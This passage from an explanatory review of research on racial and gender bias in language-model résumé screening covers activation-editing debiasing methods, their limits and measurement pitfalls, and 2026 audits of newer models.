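| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The edit also reduced all four race gaps when the prompt combined details about General Motors with the demand for the top 10%, from between 2.5 and 5.8 points to below 0.6. Karvonen and Marks summarise the remaining gaps as typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

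That limit holds for the averages but not for single instructions. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. These differences partly cancel out in the average of 0.7. Unequal treatment of individual pairs can also cancel out, as in the test of Debiased-Chat.

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. With simple prompts, the overall interview rate moved by at most 1.8 points. With Meta's details in the prompt, it fell from 39.7% to 32.9% for Mistral and rose from 53.5% to 67.0% for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, which fits Mistral but not Gemma. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both, more than it had accepted from either group, so it became less selective as well as less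 biased. Under one instruction in the General Motors test, its rate rose from 56% to 80%, although the prompt specified the top 10%.

Most of the models lost little general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

### When only a college hints at race

Employers sometimes delete names from applications, but other details can still reveal a candidate's background. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges included Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities but have mostly white students.

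When the prompt included Meta's details, all four models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, by 7.6 points in Mistral and Gemma-3 12B and by 2.3 and 2.6 points in the other two. The edit reduced the gaps to between 0.3 and 2.1 points. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B instead favoured the candidates from Georgetown and Emory, by 4.5 points under one instruction.

Removing the race direction removed most of the gap, even though the direction came from synthetic texts unrelated to these colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race. The original gap may not be entirely due to race, because a college's name also suggests prestige and location. The paper does not report a control that moves activations to the midpoint along an unrelated direction, which might also shrink the gap. Such a test would make the evidence stronger if the gap remained.

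Résumé details other than colleges can also reveal a candidate's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) asked open models to infer ethnic or cultural background from résumés without names, and they identified the intended group in 75.7% of cases. Every model was always right when the clues were obvious, but accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the faintest ones. A test with a few well-known colleges is therefore weak evidence of how an edit handles subtler signals.

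### Whether race and gender remain readable

Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions but did not train an attacker on the edited activations, so their results do not show how much information about race and gender the activations still contain. They introduce the edit as a way to remove a model's ability to represent these attributes, but their measurements match only the narrower aim they describe later, which is to stop the attributes from influencing decisions without erasing every concept of race and gender.

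Even a linear attacker might well succeed. Linear guarding requires the group means to be equal, and the rescaling in step 2 prevents the edit from making them so. Suppose the means differ by (2, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Dividing gives (1, 2), so u points in that direction. The part of the difference along u is (0.8, 1.6), and deleting it leaves (1.2, −0.6). Without rescaling, u would point along (2, 1) and the edit would delete the whole difference, as Mean Projection does. LEACE also rescales, but it undoes the rescaling before it changes the vector. Karvonen and Marks kept their version because it reduced the damage to Gemma-3's MMLU scores.

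The averages also come from synthetic texts, so they may not match those of real résumés. Nonlinear traces of a concept can remain after any edit of this kind, as they did in speech recognisers after concept scrubbing.

Any race or gender information that remains in the model after editing could affect decisions under a different prompt or after further training, so employers need to measure the gap in decisions between groups with the prompts and kinds of résumés they use.

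### Race subspaces that depend on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They invented applicants to universities and jobs, each with a few qualifications, such as grades or years of experience, and a name that suggested a race. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, while Llama hired 60% more Asian than white applicants. So the direction of bias differs between models and tests, and Gemma's was the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found.

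Their bias score keeps gaps in opposite directions from canceling out. For each set of qualifications, the model decides on four applicants, one of each race. The score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, multiplied by 100 and averaged over all profiles. It is 0 if the model always treats the four alike and 50 if it always accepts two and rejects two.

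Instructions against discrimination worked badly. A simple one raised Gemma's bias score for hiring from 8.6 to 20.3, where 0 is perfect. Four others made Gemma reject every applicant, so it scored 0 but was useless for hiring.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a subspace, a set of directions, that carries race. Their search method, distributed alignment search, learns from swaps between pairs of applicants. It takes the activation h(t) of one applicant and replaces the part inside the subspace with the corresponding part from another applicant, s:

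h′ = (I − P)h(t) + P h(s)

Here P projects onto the subspace. Training adjusts the subspace until the model makes the decision it would make if applicant t had applicant s's name. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, and swaps gave the intended decision in up to 85% of test cases.

To remove bias, the researchers edited the model's activation for each applicant at one layer, for the last token of the prompt. They either replaced the part of the activation inside the subspace with its average over all races or deleted that part. The table gives the results for Gemma.

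| Edit | Bias score, admissions | Acceptance rate | Bias score, hiring | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Race part averaged | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Race part deleted | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| 500 random dimensions deleted | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Averaging cut the bias by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Deletion worked better for admissions but made the model reject every job applicant, much as setting components to zero broke Gemma-3. For Llama, averaging cut the bias by 32% for admissions, but no edit worked for hiring.

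The subspace learned from admissions then faced three new settings:

- On hiring decisions, averaging lowered the score from 7.3 to 2.7. Deleting random dimensions did nearly as well here, lowering it to 4.0.
- When the profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the acceptance rate collapsed from 41% to 4%.
- When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.3 to 4.8. Replacing the entire activation with an average lowered it to 5.1, so the race subspace contributed little.

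Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and took their directions from synthetic texts partly to test whether those directions would work on real résumés. The directions did work, possibly because the models were four to 14 times larger, because the edit covered one direction per attribute instead of hundreds, or because it applied at every layer and token. A direction computed from group means may also depend less on the task than a subspace trained to reproduce one kind of decision. No experiment has separated these explanations.

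### Less stereotyping without forgetting the group

Two later studies measured behaviour and internal information in the same models. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2 9B to assign a gender or race to names, where the answer is often legitimate, and to professions, where it is a stereotype. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into thousands of features, few of which are active at once, and switched off the features that most affected the model's answers about names.

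For gender, this brought the answers about professions 6.1% closer to an even split, and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. For race, it brought the answers 34.2% closer, and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. The model therefore stereotyped less but could still identify people's gender and race from their names. However, the results depended heavily on how the features were chosen, and one selection method increased the racial skew by more than 95%.

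In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three models the same 111 résumés with different names and found the reverse pattern. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, but the candidates' scores along a direction for expertise did. Fuentes and Mueller computed this direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. Pushing activations against it lowered Gemma-2 9B's hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%, so the direction can affect that model's decisions. They argue that a biased score could affect decisions in other circumstances, though they did not find a prompt where it does. In Llama-3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction is not a clean measure of perceived competence.

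Removing a gender direction can also backfire. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) projected out the difference of means at five layers of Qwen models that recommended books or films, and found that this could make the recommendations for women and men more different. The edit had no midpoint, and the authors suspect that it destabilised the models. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tunes the strength of the edit. It compares a model's activations on an input with those on a copy in which the sensitive attribute has changed, shifts the activations against the difference, and tests how much each of a range of strengths reduces accuracy.

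A bias score may also fall because of some other change in how the model answers. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examines this for questions that offer "cannot be determined" as an answer. A model that picks this answer more often gets a lower bias score, even if it picks the same group whenever it does choose. The paper therefore removes the part of the direction that affects this answer before using the direction. Interview rates have a similar problem, because the gap between groups will be small if a model accepts nearly everyone or nearly no one.

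### Hiring bias in newer models

Audits from 2026 mostly confirm the direction of the bias that Karvonen and Marks reported, but with smaller gaps. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same résumé data to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The hidden race and gender biases they detected were between 2.7 and 5.1 points, all in favour of Black or female candidates. A bias counted as hidden if the model cited the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. In many other cases the models did mention race or gender in their reasoning, so the earlier study's finding that models never mention them does not hold generally.

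In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts included the firm's name and the location, but not a description of the firm's culture or a demand for the top 10%, the details that had previously produced the largest gaps.

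The preference appears to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after this training and found that it made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large. Across all the trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical white candidates. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected, and editing race and gender directions does not target that bias.

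The most recent models still respond to such signals. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, chose between two candidates, and all six leaned towards the marginalised group. The candidates' order often mattered more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the preference for the first candidate was about seven times as strong as the preference for the marginalised group. Instructions are also still unreliable. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), an instruction about applicants' names widened the gap in most comparisons.

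No one appears to have independently replicated the edit itself. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four models with at most 27 billion parameters and did not compare it with adversarial training or any other fine-tuning. Employers who use a commercial model only through its provider cannot apply the edit because they have no access to the model's activations.
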